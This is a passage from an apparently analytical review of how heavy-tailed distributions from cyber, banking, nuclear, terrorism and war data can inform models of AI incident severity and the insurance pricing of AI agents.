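*Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German…* objects that nearly all this work relies on public databases whose completeness and quality nobody can ensure. Eling and colleagues tested whether large breaches were more likely than small ones to enter the database when disclosure was voluntary. They compared incidents from the six months before and after US states began requiring firms to disclose breaches. If this bias existed, typical sizes should have fallen when the laws took effect. Most tests found no significant change, but some states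 had as few as ten incidents in each period, so the tests could have missed a moderate bias.

Modellers have not settled on a single distribution. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) draws cyber losses from a lognormal but acknowledges that this understates the extreme tail.

### One fault, many companies

The most useful recent data concern single events that harmed many organisations. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find more than 150 such events among cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. One was the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. A flaw in a widely used AI model is more like that update than like a theft from one company.

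They measured size by the number of insured victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject a power law (p = 0.52). The reported exponent of 1.74 is for the density, so the tail exponent α is 0.74, and raising the size threshold tenfold makes events above it about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference was far from significant.

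Henderson and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and calculated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data should occur every 206 years on average. They estimate that it would cost about $200 billion, which they describe as manageable for insurers. However, they averaged return periods instead of annual probabilities, which makes the event look rarer. If one fit gives 50 years and another gives 362, the mean is 206 years, but averaging the annual probabilities gives one event every 88 years. Their return periods had a standard deviation of 621 years, so the effect could be large.

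The dollar figure is also based on the assumption that 100 times as many victims means 100 times the loss. Of the four largest known events in the data, CrowdStrike's update cost the most but ranked third by number of victims.

### Breaches come unevenly, but large ones do not come in runs

Edwards and colleagues also ran something close to the severity test that nobody has yet published for AI incidents. They fitted financial time-series models to the logarithms of breach sizes, in order of disclosure. The best GARCH model was GARCH(0,0), which has no volatility clustering, and past sizes did not help predict the next one. Sizes did not differ significantly between days with few breaches and days with many.

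The number of breaches per day varied more than a Poisson process allows. A negative binomial distribution fitted well, and its parameters imply a variance between 1.1 and 1.4 times the mean. Breaches of 500,000 records or more fitted a Poisson distribution, although with only 214 of them, a small excess variance would be hard to detect. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the extra variation in daily counts arises because different kinds of breach occur at different rates, or because companies announce breaches on Fridays and before holidays to attract less attention.

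Others attribute the unevenness to self-excitation. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites evidence that Hawkes models describe breaches from the same source, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, more realistically than Poisson models do. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) cites two studies in which Hawkes models captured clustering in the timing of cyber incidents. But the financial studies showed that a Hawkes model can outperform a Poisson model simply because the underlying rate changed.

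Attempted attacks cluster much more strongly than disclosed breaches. Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, studied 251 million alerts from intrusion detection software at a US university. The variance of the number of alerts per minute was about 1,800 times the mean. Hawkes models captured self-excitation in parts of the data but did not generalise across alert severities and timescales, so Gurjar and Camp switched to machine learning. But one automated scan can set off thousands of alerts, just as one AI incident can generate many news reports. The alerts also measure attempts, most of which probably cause no loss.

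### Bank losses and the end of Basel's internal models

Banks and regulators have already tried to base decisions on very heavy-tailed incident data. In 2004, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, issued rules that let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability.

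Marco Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, fitted generalised Pareto distributions to about 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee. The shape parameter ξ ranged from 0.85 to 1.39 across eight business lines, which means tail exponents from 1.18 down to 0.72. Six of the eight fitted distributions had an infinite mean.

Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin (2006) discussed such estimates in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. One consequence is that diversification appears to increase risk. If two independent business lines each have losses with tail exponent α, a very large combined loss is about twice as likely as an equally large loss in one line, so the extreme VaR of the pair is about 2^(1/α) times that of one line. At α = 0.72 this factor is 2.6, so the combined VaR exceeds the sum of the two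 separate VaRs.

They also warned that mixing different kinds of losses can produce an infinite-mean estimate. Moscadelli pooled banks of very different sizes, so his estimates don't show that any individual bank's losses had an infinite mean.

The required capital is also extremely sensitive to the exponent. Take an invented bank that has ten losses above $1 million a year, with a power-law tail from that point. The chance that one of them exceeds x million dollars is about 10 · x^(−α) for large x. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives

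VaR ≈ 10,000^(1/α) million dollars.

The bank needs about $4 billion using Eling and colleagues' exponent of 1.11 for negligent operational losses, but $12 billion using their estimate of 0.98 from the same data at a lower threshold. The 95% interval around 1.11 gives a range of $1.3 billion to $16 billion.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the internal models, and its final rules of December 2017 replaced them with a standard formula. The Committee objected to the models' complexity and to the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' capital figures hard to compare. It had not concluded that operational losses have light tails. The new formula uses the size of a bank's business and, unless national regulators choose otherwise, its average annual losses over ten years. That average is unstable when α is near 1, but every bank calculates it the same way.

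### Marine claims, reactor accidents and terrorist attacks

The tails of insurance losses can vary widely even within the industry. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) reports an extreme value index (another name for ξ) between 0.8 and 1.1 for large marine liability claims. The tail exponent α is therefore between about 0.9 and 1.25, so the variance is infinite and the mean may be too. For another set of insurance losses, *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) estimates an index of 0.577, or α ≈ 1.7, from 53 distinct amounts above the threshold. Policy limits hid the full size of some of those losses, and the largest observed loss suggests a slightly heavier tail than the fitted one.

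Reactor accident costs have one of the heaviest tails. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compiled the costs of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became heavier, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6. The most extreme accidents were larger than expected even under this power law. These conclusions depend heavily on Chernobyl and Fukushima, whose costs are uncertain.

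They also criticised the International Nuclear Event Scale, which stops at level 7. Each level should be about ten times as severe as the one below, but the ratings did not match costs consistently. On a scale consistent with costs, Fukushima would have been between levels 10 and 11. MIT's five-level ratings of AI incidents are also capped, so they cannot show how far an incident exceeds the threshold for the top level.

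Terrorist attacks have a less extreme tail, and their severity has a clearer unit, deaths. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. For deaths per attack, α was about 1.4, which gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 over the whole period, depending on whether the tail was modelled as a power law, a stretched exponential or a lognormal. The calculation assumes that attacks were independent and that their severity distribution did not change over the four decades.

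The timing of terrorist attacks resembles that of data breaches. In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (2012), Clauset and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that groups attack more often as they grow and gain experience, but that the severity of their attacks does not depend on size or experience.

### Borrowing a distribution until AI data exist

Insurers often have too few large claims to fit a tail. According to Albrecher and Beirlant, they then combine their own claims with data on related risks and expert opinion, and sometimes have to set a price without any data. Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* proposes a similar approach for AI, in which a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process stands in for the unknown AI one.

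Besides adding an extreme tail to a model of older machinery, Perrier suggests starting with the distribution of the process that AI replaces. The analyst then refits the parameters as AI data arrive, tests the fit, and switches to a heavier-tailed family if the fit is poor. This should work well for ordinary failures, which soon provide plenty of data, but the estimated tail will depend on the starting distribution for much longer.

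Suppose an analyst borrows 50 large losses with α = 0.7 and then observes ten large AI losses that on their own give α = 1.5. Treating all 60 as equally informative gives

α = 60 / (50/0.7 + 10/1.5) = 0.77.

The AI data have hardly changed the estimate. If the analyst gives each borrowed loss a tenth of the weight, the estimate becomes 1.09 and the mean becomes finite. Only a judgement about how similar the two fields are can justify either weight.

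Data used as a guide to AI incident severity should measure harm in the same unit as the model. An exponent for stolen records can't be used directly in a model of dollar losses, because converting it to dollars changes it from 0.7 to 0.92, and neither exponent is much use for modelling deaths.

The comparison dataset should also have a reporting rule similar to the AI incident database's, because selective reporting can change the tail exponent estimated from the records. A complete insurance file and an AI incident database could therefore have different exponents even if the underlying harms had identical distributions.

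The cause of the harm matters most when extrapolating to sizes not yet observed. Maillart and Sornette explained their exponent using two facts: organisation sizes have an exponent of about 1, and the largest possible breach grows as organisation size to the power 1.3. Dividing 1 by 1.3 gives their exponent of 0.77. A fault that reaches all the users of an AI system could produce a heavy tail similarly. Support for Maillart and Sornette's explanation is mixed, however, because Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between the enrolment of US universities and the size of their breaches.

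Different types of AI incident need different comparisons. Cyber events that affect multiple companies are a reasonable comparison for faults in shared models, and terrorist attacks may be informative about deliberate misuse. Neither would be a sensible comparison for collisions of individual robotaxis.

### Do these fields agree on more than "not Gaussian"?

For cyber, operational and accident losses, the standard deviation of past losses is a poor measure of risk. Their estimated exponents are all below 2, so the variance is infinite if the power laws are right, whereas an exponent near 3 gives stock returns a finite variance. The lognormal alternative has a finite variance, but the mean can still be impractical to estimate. In the lognormal fit for malicious breaches, the standard deviation is 216 times the mean, so estimating the mean to within 10% (one standard error) would take nearly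 five million breaches.

Findings differ across fields on whether mean severity is finite and whether the tail is a power law or a lognormal. Evidence from breaches and terrorism suggests that the number of events varies unevenly over time but that unusually severe events do not come in runs, though two fields are too few to establish a general rule.

Even the agreement on very heavy tails arises partly because statisticians interested in extremes choose to study disasters. Adding deaths per car crash to the table would make the results less uniform. The table therefore gives plausible comparisons for AI incidents that can grow very large, but it is not a representative sample of accidents.

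| Field | Unit | Best-supported distribution | Tail exponent α | Closeness to AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-company cyber events | Insured victims | Power law or lognormal | 0.74 | High for faults in shared models |
| Data breaches | Records or identities | Lognormal overall; power law also fits the tail | About 0.4–0.8 | Medium: similar reporting, but mostly one organisation at a time |
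| Cyber losses | Dollars | Power-law tail | About 0.6–1.2 | Medium to high for financial harm |
| Other operational losses | Money | Generalised Pareto tail | About 0.7–1.2 | Medium: varied failures, incomplete reporting |
| Marine liability | Money | Power-law tail | About 0.9–1.25 | Low: different causes and policy limits |
| Nuclear accidents | Dollars | Power law, with even larger extremes | 0.5–0.6 | Low, except for rare failures of critical systems |
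| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | Power law; lognormal also possible | About 1.4 | Medium for deliberate misuse, low otherwise |

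## Which properties of returns have no counterpart in incident data?

Data breaches and terrorist attacks have heavy tails although they resemble price changes in few other ways, so AI harm could have a heavy tail without matching markets in every respect. But a model borrowed from finance makes further assumptions, some of which make no sense for incidents. Three of the eleven facts on Cont's list have no counterpart in incident data. Researchers have tested few of the other eight on AI incidents, and none on amounts of harm.

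| Cont's fact | Counterpart in incident data | Tested on AI incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Absence of autocorrelation | None, because severities have no sign | Not applicable |
| 2. Heavy tails | A few incidents do far more harm than the rest | Only on news reports per incident |
| 3. Gain/loss asymmetry | None, because every incident is a loss | Not applicable |
| 4. Aggregational Gaussianity | Total harm looks more Gaussian over longer periods | No |
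| 5. Intermittency | Severe incidents come in irregular bursts | Only on counts of incidents of all sizes |
| 6. Volatility clustering | Severe incidents tend to follow severe ones | No |
| 7. Conditional heavy tails | Severities keep a heavy tail after adjustment for type, period and exposure | No |
| 8. Slow decay | The correlation between severities fades slowly as incidents get further apart | No |
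| 9. Leverage effect | None, because it compares gains with losses | Not applicable |
| 10. Volume/volatility correlation | Incidents are more severe when they are more frequent | Only indirectly, on ratings of vehicle incidents |
| 11. Asymmetry in timescales | Average severity over long periods predicts severity over short ones better than the reverse | No |

Many of these gaps exist because incident data lack measurements of harm. The MIT data that Giudici and colleagues used have 30 ratings for each incident, covering direct, indirect and inferred severity for ten types of harm. Because these ratings only rank severity, they could reveal runs of severe incidents (facts 6 and 8), but not the totals or tails that facts 2, 4 and 7 require.

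Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between monthly counts of vehicle incidents and monthly severity totals, which serves as the indirect test of fact 10. But the totals tend to rise with the counts anyway. With the weights they used, the correlation would be about 0.8 even if severity were unrelated to frequency, so a value of 0.47 is not evidence that months with more incidents have worse ones.

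### Returns have a sign and a fixed interval

A stock has a return for every minute of the trading day, even if nobody trades. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues gave minutes without trades a return of zero, because the last price still stood. An analyst can likewise enter zero harm for a month without recorded incidents, but that zero might only mean that nobody noticed the harm. More than half of the months in the AIID's vehicle series have no recorded incidents.

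The alternative is to order the incidents and ignore the gaps between them, as event-time does for trades. This treats two incidents a day apart like two incidents a year apart. Choosing between clock-time and event-time can change the result even in markets, where the correlation between volume and volatility appeared in clock-time but not in event-time. Irregular timing therefore weakens the case for borrowing a clustering model such as GARCH, which updates the variance once per interval. It doesn't affect heavy tails, because the size distribution of a set of events doesn't depend on their spacing.

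Incidents also lack the positive or negative sign that returns have. Gain/loss asymmetry is a difference between large falls and large rises in price, and the leverage effect is higher volatility after a fall than after a rise. An incident database contains only the equivalent of falls, so it can't show either property. This weakens the comparison only slightly, because neither property appeared consistently when Ratliff-Crain's team tested individual stocks.

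The absence of autocorrelation is much better established, but applying it to incidents would contradict volatility clustering. Returns can have both properties because only their absolute values are correlated. A severity is never negative, so it equals its absolute value, and the correlation between successive severities would have to be both close to zero (fact 1) and clearly positive (fact 6).

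### Nobody trades away a predictable incident

Cont, Potters and Bouchaud, in *Scaling in stock market data*, explain why returns have so little autocorrelation. If a rise today made a rise tomorrow likely, traders would buy today, which would raise the price at once and remove the expected gain. In the liquid markets the paper covers, this trading leaves almost no correlation between price changes after about 15 minutes.

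AI incidents have no such mechanism. A developer that foresees a failure may be able to prevent it, but it may also lack a remedy, or release the system anyway because other people will bear most of the harm. Predictable incidents can therefore recur for years. This difference does not affect the case for heavy tails or weaken the case for clustering. Incident severities could be more predictable than returns.

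Cont and colleagues used the same property to criticise another analogy, between exchange rates and turbulent fluids. Physicists had drawn it because changes in price and changes in velocity have similarly shaped distributions, but velocity changes in a turbulent flow are strongly correlated, unlike price changes. Two processes can thus have similar tails but behave differently over time, which is a good reason to test AI incidents for clustering separately instead of inferring it from a heavy tail.

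### Old incidents from retired systems

The systems behind AI incidents change quickly. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so an incident from two years ago may involve a model that hardly anyone still uses. Self-driving systems stay in use longer, but their collision record is also unstable. Abraham and colleagues applied a break-finding algorithm to California's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025 and found five breaks. One, in August 2023, was close to Cruise's suspension that October. In an analysis of Cruise's collisions alone, a break coincided with the suspension.

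Some of these breaks reflect how much the cars drove rather than how safely they drove. Deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the ten years of the AIID's vehicle series. For December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues divided 39 AIID incidents, some of which happened outside California, by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California, and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an estimated 0.023 per month, or about 1.1 over the whole period. That would be a large improvement, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

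After a system is replaced, its incidents stay in the record and can dominate the estimated tail. Suppose an old system and a new one have each caused half of the recorded incidents, and severities follow power laws from size 1 upward, with tail exponent α = 1 for the old system and α = 2 for the new one. One in a hundred of the old system's incidents exceeds size 100, compared with one in ten thousand of the new system's. The old system therefore accounts for about 99% of the incidents above that size, and a tail fitted to the whole record would greatly overstate the current risk.

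The opposite error is more dangerous. If the new system is the one with α = 1, and it accounts for only 20 of 2,000 incidents because it has just been released, the expected number of incidents above size 100 is about 0.4, half from each system. There is a two-thirds chance that the record contains none, so we would probably get no warning from it.

Safeguards are another difference, because a company may withdraw a system after a severe incident, as Cruise did. If companies usually respond like this, severe incidents should be less likely to come in runs, which weakens the case for clustering but not for heavy tails. Safeguards are least likely to work when nobody controls the technology. Abraham and colleagues report that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but that later government frameworks had either no effect or the opposite of the intended one. The TikTok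 result is fragile because the AIID was then recording only about one deepfake incident every four months.

### Markets change too

One objection is that markets have also been transformed, yet have kept most of their statistical regularities. Eight of Cont's eleven facts still held in the Ratliff-Crain data. By 2018 US stocks traded on 13 exchanges and many private venues, and computers had taken over most of the steps from placing an order to completing a trade. About 30% of the trades in the data took place off the exchanges, and the off-exchange share later rose to roughly 45%.

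This is good evidence that a statistical pattern can outlast the technology that produced it, but it supports only a general claim about AI. The market facts kept their form, while the fitted exponents varied from stock to stock. The basic activity also stayed the same, since buyers and sellers still agree on prices for shares. A chatbot, a robotaxi and an agent with access to a company's bank account have less in common with one another. Researchers know the market facts survived because they retested them on more than 230 million trades from five months. No generation of AI systems has produced close to that many incidents.

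Wars are a closer comparison in this respect, because they are separate events and their technology and causes have changed greatly. Statisticians disagree about whether their severity has changed. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found no trend in the frequency of large conflicts over the last 500 years. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes in the distribution of deaths around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

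One reason for the disagreement is that extreme events are rare. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) counts five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. If the true rate were twice as high and wars occurred independently, a 64-year period would still have five or fewer such wars about 7% of the time, so a halving of the risk could go unnoticed for that long.

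Changes in the tail exponent are also hard to detect. Fagan and colleagues simulated records of 600 events in which α rose from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. Most of the standard methods they tried did not find exactly one change. A method that allowed at most one change did better than most, but only about 20% of the changes it found were within eight events of the true one.

A change in the exponent is much easier to detect when its date is known in advance. The difference between exponents of 1.05 and 1.55 is 4.6 standard errors with 300 events on each side of the change, but only 1.5 with 30. Release dates of AI systems are usually public, so the main obstacle is the shortage of severe incidents.

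Replacement therefore weakens any forecast that applies a tail exponent or clustering estimate from old systems to new ones. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that severities have a heavy tail. If that tail comes from the enormous differences in how many people AI systems reach, it should persist as long as those differences do.

### Upper limits and the shadow mean

A power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean, which is impossible for deaths, however well the power law fits, because no incident can kill more people than are alive. Price rises have no such upper limit, and stock returns have a finite mean anyway because their exponent is near 3.

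Cirillo and Taleb faced this problem with 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. They first rescaled each death toll to the world population of 2015, so that a conflict that killed 1% of humanity counts as 72 million deaths. Then they applied a transformation that removes the upper limit:

z = L − H · ln[(H − y)/(H − L)],

where y is the rescaled number of deaths, L is the smallest number considered and H is the limit of 7.2 billion. Small values barely change: 72 million becomes 72.4 million. Larger values stretch more and more, so that half of humanity becomes 5 billion and 99% becomes 33 billion. As y approaches H, z approaches infinity.

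The transformed data have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb could fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, they estimated ξ = 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13, or α = 0.63. They then converted the fitted distribution back with

y = H − (H − L) · e^((L − z)/H),

which never exceeds H and so gives a finite mean. They call it the shadow mean, because it is not directly visible in the data.

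Their shadow mean for conflicts above the threshold is 36.9 million deaths, 2.08 times the sample mean of 17.7 million. The ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88 for other thresholds. Their formula and fitted parameters give about 30.5 million, or 1.7 times the sample mean, so one of the printed figures seems to be wrong. The exact limit H matters fairly little, since raising it to 9 billion increases the published figure from 36.9 million to 40.4 million.

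The shape of the tail near the limit matters more, and there are no data there. In their dataset, no conflict killed more than 19% of the world's population, but under the fitted distribution, conflicts deadlier than that account for more than 60% of the shadow mean. The sample mean may well be too low, but most of the correction depends on conflicts deadlier than any in the dataset.

Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, made this objection to *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which applied the same transformation to deaths in epidemics. Nothing in the data justifies that particular transformation, and countless others would also respect the limit. Corral kept the exponent at 0.617 and calculated the mean for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths under several alternatives:

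| Assumed end of the tail | Mean deaths |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 25.7 million |
| Sharp cut-off at the world population | 17.9 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of a tenth of the world population | 6.5 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of a hundredth of the world population | 2.6 million |

Corral also showed that the transformation concentrates probability just below the limit, so an epidemic that kills nearly everyone becomes more likely than one that kills somewhat fewer people. This implication is hard to defend for epidemics or wars.

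In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) defended the transformation as smoother than a sharp cut-off, which they said would give a higher mean. Corral's figures show that a sharp cut-off gives a lower mean, and the algebra confirms this. When the limit is far above the threshold, the mean under a sharp cut-off is α/Γ(2 − α) times the shadow mean, where Γ is the gamma function. This ratio is below 1 whenever α is below 1. For the war data, a sharp cut-off would lower the mean from about 30.5 million to about 21 million, which is only 1.2 times the sample mean.

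The war data are open to question too. Fagan and colleagues note that Cirillo and Taleb did not publish their dataset, and that the size of a conflict can depend heavily on definitions. Estimates of deaths in the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China run from 10 million to 70 million, while one standard dataset lists about 111,000 battle deaths for its second phase and none for the first. The heavy tail is more secure than the mean, because when Cirillo and Taleb resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of the samples.

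For most AI incidents, the relevant limit is much lower than the world population. A chatbot fault can't directly harm more people than use the chatbot, and a single robotaxi can hit only a few. A limit close to the size of ordinary incidents, like the robotaxi's, removes the heavy tail. If the limit is thousands of times larger than ordinary incidents, it rules out an infinite mean but hardly changes the probability of losses well below the limit. Corral concludes that analysts should measure such risks with something other than the mean, and the probability of exceeding a stated size is an obvious candidate.

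The limit can also rise. If α is below 1 and the limit grows in proportion to the number of users, the mean grows roughly as the number of users to the power 1 − α. With α at 0.7, a tenfold increase in users about doubles the average harm per incident, even though the exponent has not changed. Corral warns that the limit need not grow in proportion to the size of the system, so the true increase could be larger or smaller. In either case, past averages would be misleading because they come from a time when the largest possible incident was smaller.

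## How should AI incident severities be modelled now?

Incident records contain too few measured losses to identify one model of AI harm, but insurers, developers and regulators still need estimates. A sensible approach is to separately model the number of incidents, the size of each one and the links between them. Better data on one part can then replace an assumption without changing the others.

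Actuaries have long worked this way. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies the method to AI subscriptions. Its suggested tools include a negative binomial distribution for the number of requests, a lognormal for the cost of each, and a generalised Pareto tail for catastrophes. Applying the same formulas to AI incidents involves much more guesswork, because providers meter every request and know roughly what it cost, but nobody meters harm.

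### A model in four parts

The first part is the count, again modelled as negative binomial. The expected count is m = r · E, where r is the number of incidents per unit of exposure and E is the exposure. The variance is m + d · m², where d is the dispersion parameter. Suppose a company's AI agents cause one incident per two million tasks and perform 20 million tasks a year, so m is 10. With a Poisson count (d = 0), the standard deviation is 3.2, and a year without incidents is expected about once in 22,000 years. With d = 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.5, and such a year is expected about once in 1,000 years. Real counts may vary even more, since the AIID's monthly vehicle series implies a d of 0.34. Part of that figure comes from growth in the incident rate.

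For the sizes, the analyst picks a threshold u that is high enough for the record above it to be nearly complete, but low enough to leave at least a few dozen incidents. A lognormal, or simply the recorded losses themselves, can describe the sizes below u. Above it, the generalised Pareto distribution gives

P(X > x) = p_u · [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ),

where p_u is the share of incidents larger than u. The tail needs its own fit because most incidents are ordinary. If one distribution had to fit everything, the ordinary incidents would largely determine the estimated probability of a disaster.

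The third part is dependence between losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* analyses an insurer whose customers all face the same rare shock, such as a faulty model update. If the shock has probability q and raises the average claim from μ₀ to μ₁, then as the number of customers grows,

variance of the average claim → q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

If claims were independent, this variance would go to zero as the number of customers grew. Suppose the average claim is 1 in a normal year and 50 in a shock year, and q is 1%. The expected claim is 1.49, but the standard deviation of the average claim stays near 4.9 whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million. An insurer that charges twice the expected claim still can't pay all its claims in a shock year unless it has other capital.

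A shared fault should enter the model only once. If the severity data record a faulty update as a single large incident, the severity tail already includes the dependence between customers' losses, and a separate shock would count it twice. If the data list each customer's loss separately, the shock is needed. A GARCH-style equation would add another kind of dependence, in which severe incidents tend to follow one another, but no incident data have yet shown this pattern.

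The last part is the summary. For the generalised Pareto tail, the expected shortfall is

ES_q = (VaR_q + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ), if ξ is below 1.

If ξ is 1 or more (α of 1 or less), the expected shortfall is infinite, so the analyst has to either cap losses at a stated maximum or report the probability of exceeding a stated size.

To simulate one year's total, a computer draws the number of incidents, draws a size for each, and adds up the sizes, plus the shared shock if that year has one. It repeats this for perhaps a million simulated years. The expected shortfall at the 99% level is the average total across the worst 1% of those years.

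### Three severity models with the same mean

The choice of severity distribution can make little difference to one estimate and a huge difference to another. The table compares three distributions with a mean loss of 1. The Gaussian and the lognormal both have a standard deviation of 3. The third is a Pareto distribution, which follows a power law over its whole range. Its α is 1.5, so its variance is infinite.

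| | Gaussian | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded by one incident in 1,000 | 10 | 34 | 33 |
| Average loss beyond that point | 11 | 58 | 100 |
| Loss exceeded by one incident in a million | 15 | 429 | 3,333 |
| Average loss beyond that point | 16 | 606 | 10,000 |

A few incidents are enough to rule out this Gaussian. Under it, 37% of incidents would have a negative loss, so the chance of ten positive losses in a row would be about 1%.

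The lognormal and the Pareto are much harder to tell apart in the tail. Their 1-in-1,000 losses are almost identical, but their expected shortfalls at that level differ by a factor of 1.7, and their one-in-a-million losses by a factor of nearly eight. Reporting only the 1-in-1,000 loss would therefore hide how much the choice between them matters.

The two tails look alike at first because the lognormal's survival function has nearly the same slope as the Pareto's on a log-log plot. The lognormal's slope is equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.4 at the 1-in-20 loss, close to the Pareto's 1.5, but the equivalent exponent rises to 2.2 at the 1-in-1,000 loss and 3.3 at the one-in-a-million loss. Of the 50 largest losses in a record of 1,000 incidents, about 40 lie between the 1-in-20 and 1-in-100 losses, where the lognormal's equivalent exponent is still below 1.8. Such a record probably contains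 no loss above 100 under either model (a 93% chance for the lognormal and 82% for the Pareto).

A complete record would make these two distributions easy to tell apart by their small losses, because half of the lognormal losses are below one-third and none of the Pareto losses are. But that would only show which one describes small incidents better, since distributions with the same body can have either tail.

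The estimate would be very uncertain even if we knew the tail was a power law. With 1,000 incidents, the largest 50 give an exponent of 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.21. Two standard errors either way put the one-in-a-million loss between about 680 and 57,000.

How much this matters depends on exposure. At ten incidents a year, a loss that occurs in one incident in a million comes about once in 100,000 years, and a company might reasonably ignore it. If use grows a thousandfold and the incident rate per task stays the same, that loss comes about once a century. The part of the severity distribution that nobody has observed then becomes relevant to ordinary planning, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

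### How many incidents does a mean need?

Losses with a finite mean can still vary so much that no realistic record reveals it. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of this problem that runs from 0 for a Gaussian to 1 for the heaviest tails. Let M(n) be the average absolute difference between the sum of n losses and its expected value. The measure compares two sample sizes, n₀ and n:

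κ = 2 − ln(n/n₀) / ln[M(n)/M(n₀)].

For a Gaussian, M(n) grows as the square root of n, so κ is zero. For a power law with α between 1 and 2, M(n) grows approximately as n^(1/α) in large samples, and κ approaches 2 − α. The error of the sample mean is M(n)/n, so it shrinks more slowly the closer κ is to 1.

The next table applies this to losses with a mean of 1. The sample sizes come from the limiting distributions of large sums and are approximate.

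| Distribution | κ in large samples | Incidents needed for an average error of 10% | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 3 | 0 | 570 | 4 times as much |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.5 | 1,500 | 8 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 million | 64 times |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 0.9 | 7 trillion | 2,048 times |

If each of the 9,001 incidents in the three merged public databases had a reliable size, they would be plenty for α = 1.5 but useless for α = 1.2. Many exponents estimated for cyber and operational losses are below 1.2. The lognormal is awkward here because its κ falls to zero in large enough samples, whatever its parameters. When log severity has a small standard deviation, κ is near zero even in small samples, but when the standard deviation is large, κ stays high at any sample size an analyst is likely to have.

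The sample mean is also more often too low than too high, because most samples lack the rare losses that contribute much of the true mean. In large samples from a power law with α between 1 and 2, the sample mean is below the true mean with probability 1/α, which is 67% for α = 1.5 and 83% for α = 1.2. An insurer that sets premiums from average past losses will therefore usually charge too little, and will find this out only when a very large claim arrives.

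### How insurers price AI risk without claims data

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* contains one of the few explicit severity models for AI agents. It bases its price on the customer, the task and the agent's trace (the log of its actions), and assumes lognormal losses with different parameters for four kinds of task. Financial claims have a median of about $163,000 and a mean of $501,000, while coding claims have a mean of $24,300.

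Incident data neither support nor contradict these distributions. The paper explains that insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents, so it chose the severities by scenario and checked their scale against 31 public losses. Most of those losses came from data breaches, outages and other failures that did not involve AI agents. The paper's largest financial example is the $460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 2012 through faulty automated trading. Under the paper's lognormal distribution, one financial claim in 17 million would be that large. Under a Pareto distribution with the same mean and α = 1.5, it would be one in 144,000. This one loss can't show which distribution is closer to reality, because nobody knows how many smaller failures to count alongside it.

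The paper's main test can't settle this either. On simulated customers, pricing by trace reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The correct price in that simulation was the true probability of failure multiplied by the mean of the assumed lognormal. The result therefore shows that traces help to rank customers by risk, but it would be the same if the real tail were far heavier. Experts also accepted 295 of 300 labels in a review, which supports the labelling rules but not the dollar amounts.

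The simulations give good reason to charge explicitly for tail risk. The premium adds λ times the expected shortfall at the 95% level to the expected loss. With λ = 0.3, premiums covered claims and costs in 23.8% of simulated portfolios, compared with 1.7% under a rival formula. With λ = 1, the figures were 79.8% and 4.5%. Without extra safety controls, however, the higher charge also cut the share of simulated deployments worth insuring from 78.7% to 51.5%.

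*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which has co-authors from insurers, AI companies and research groups such as GovAI, predicts that conventional actuarial models will lag behind the technology. It cites evidence that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. It therefore recommends using performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data", along with a shared incident database and models of AI catastrophes.

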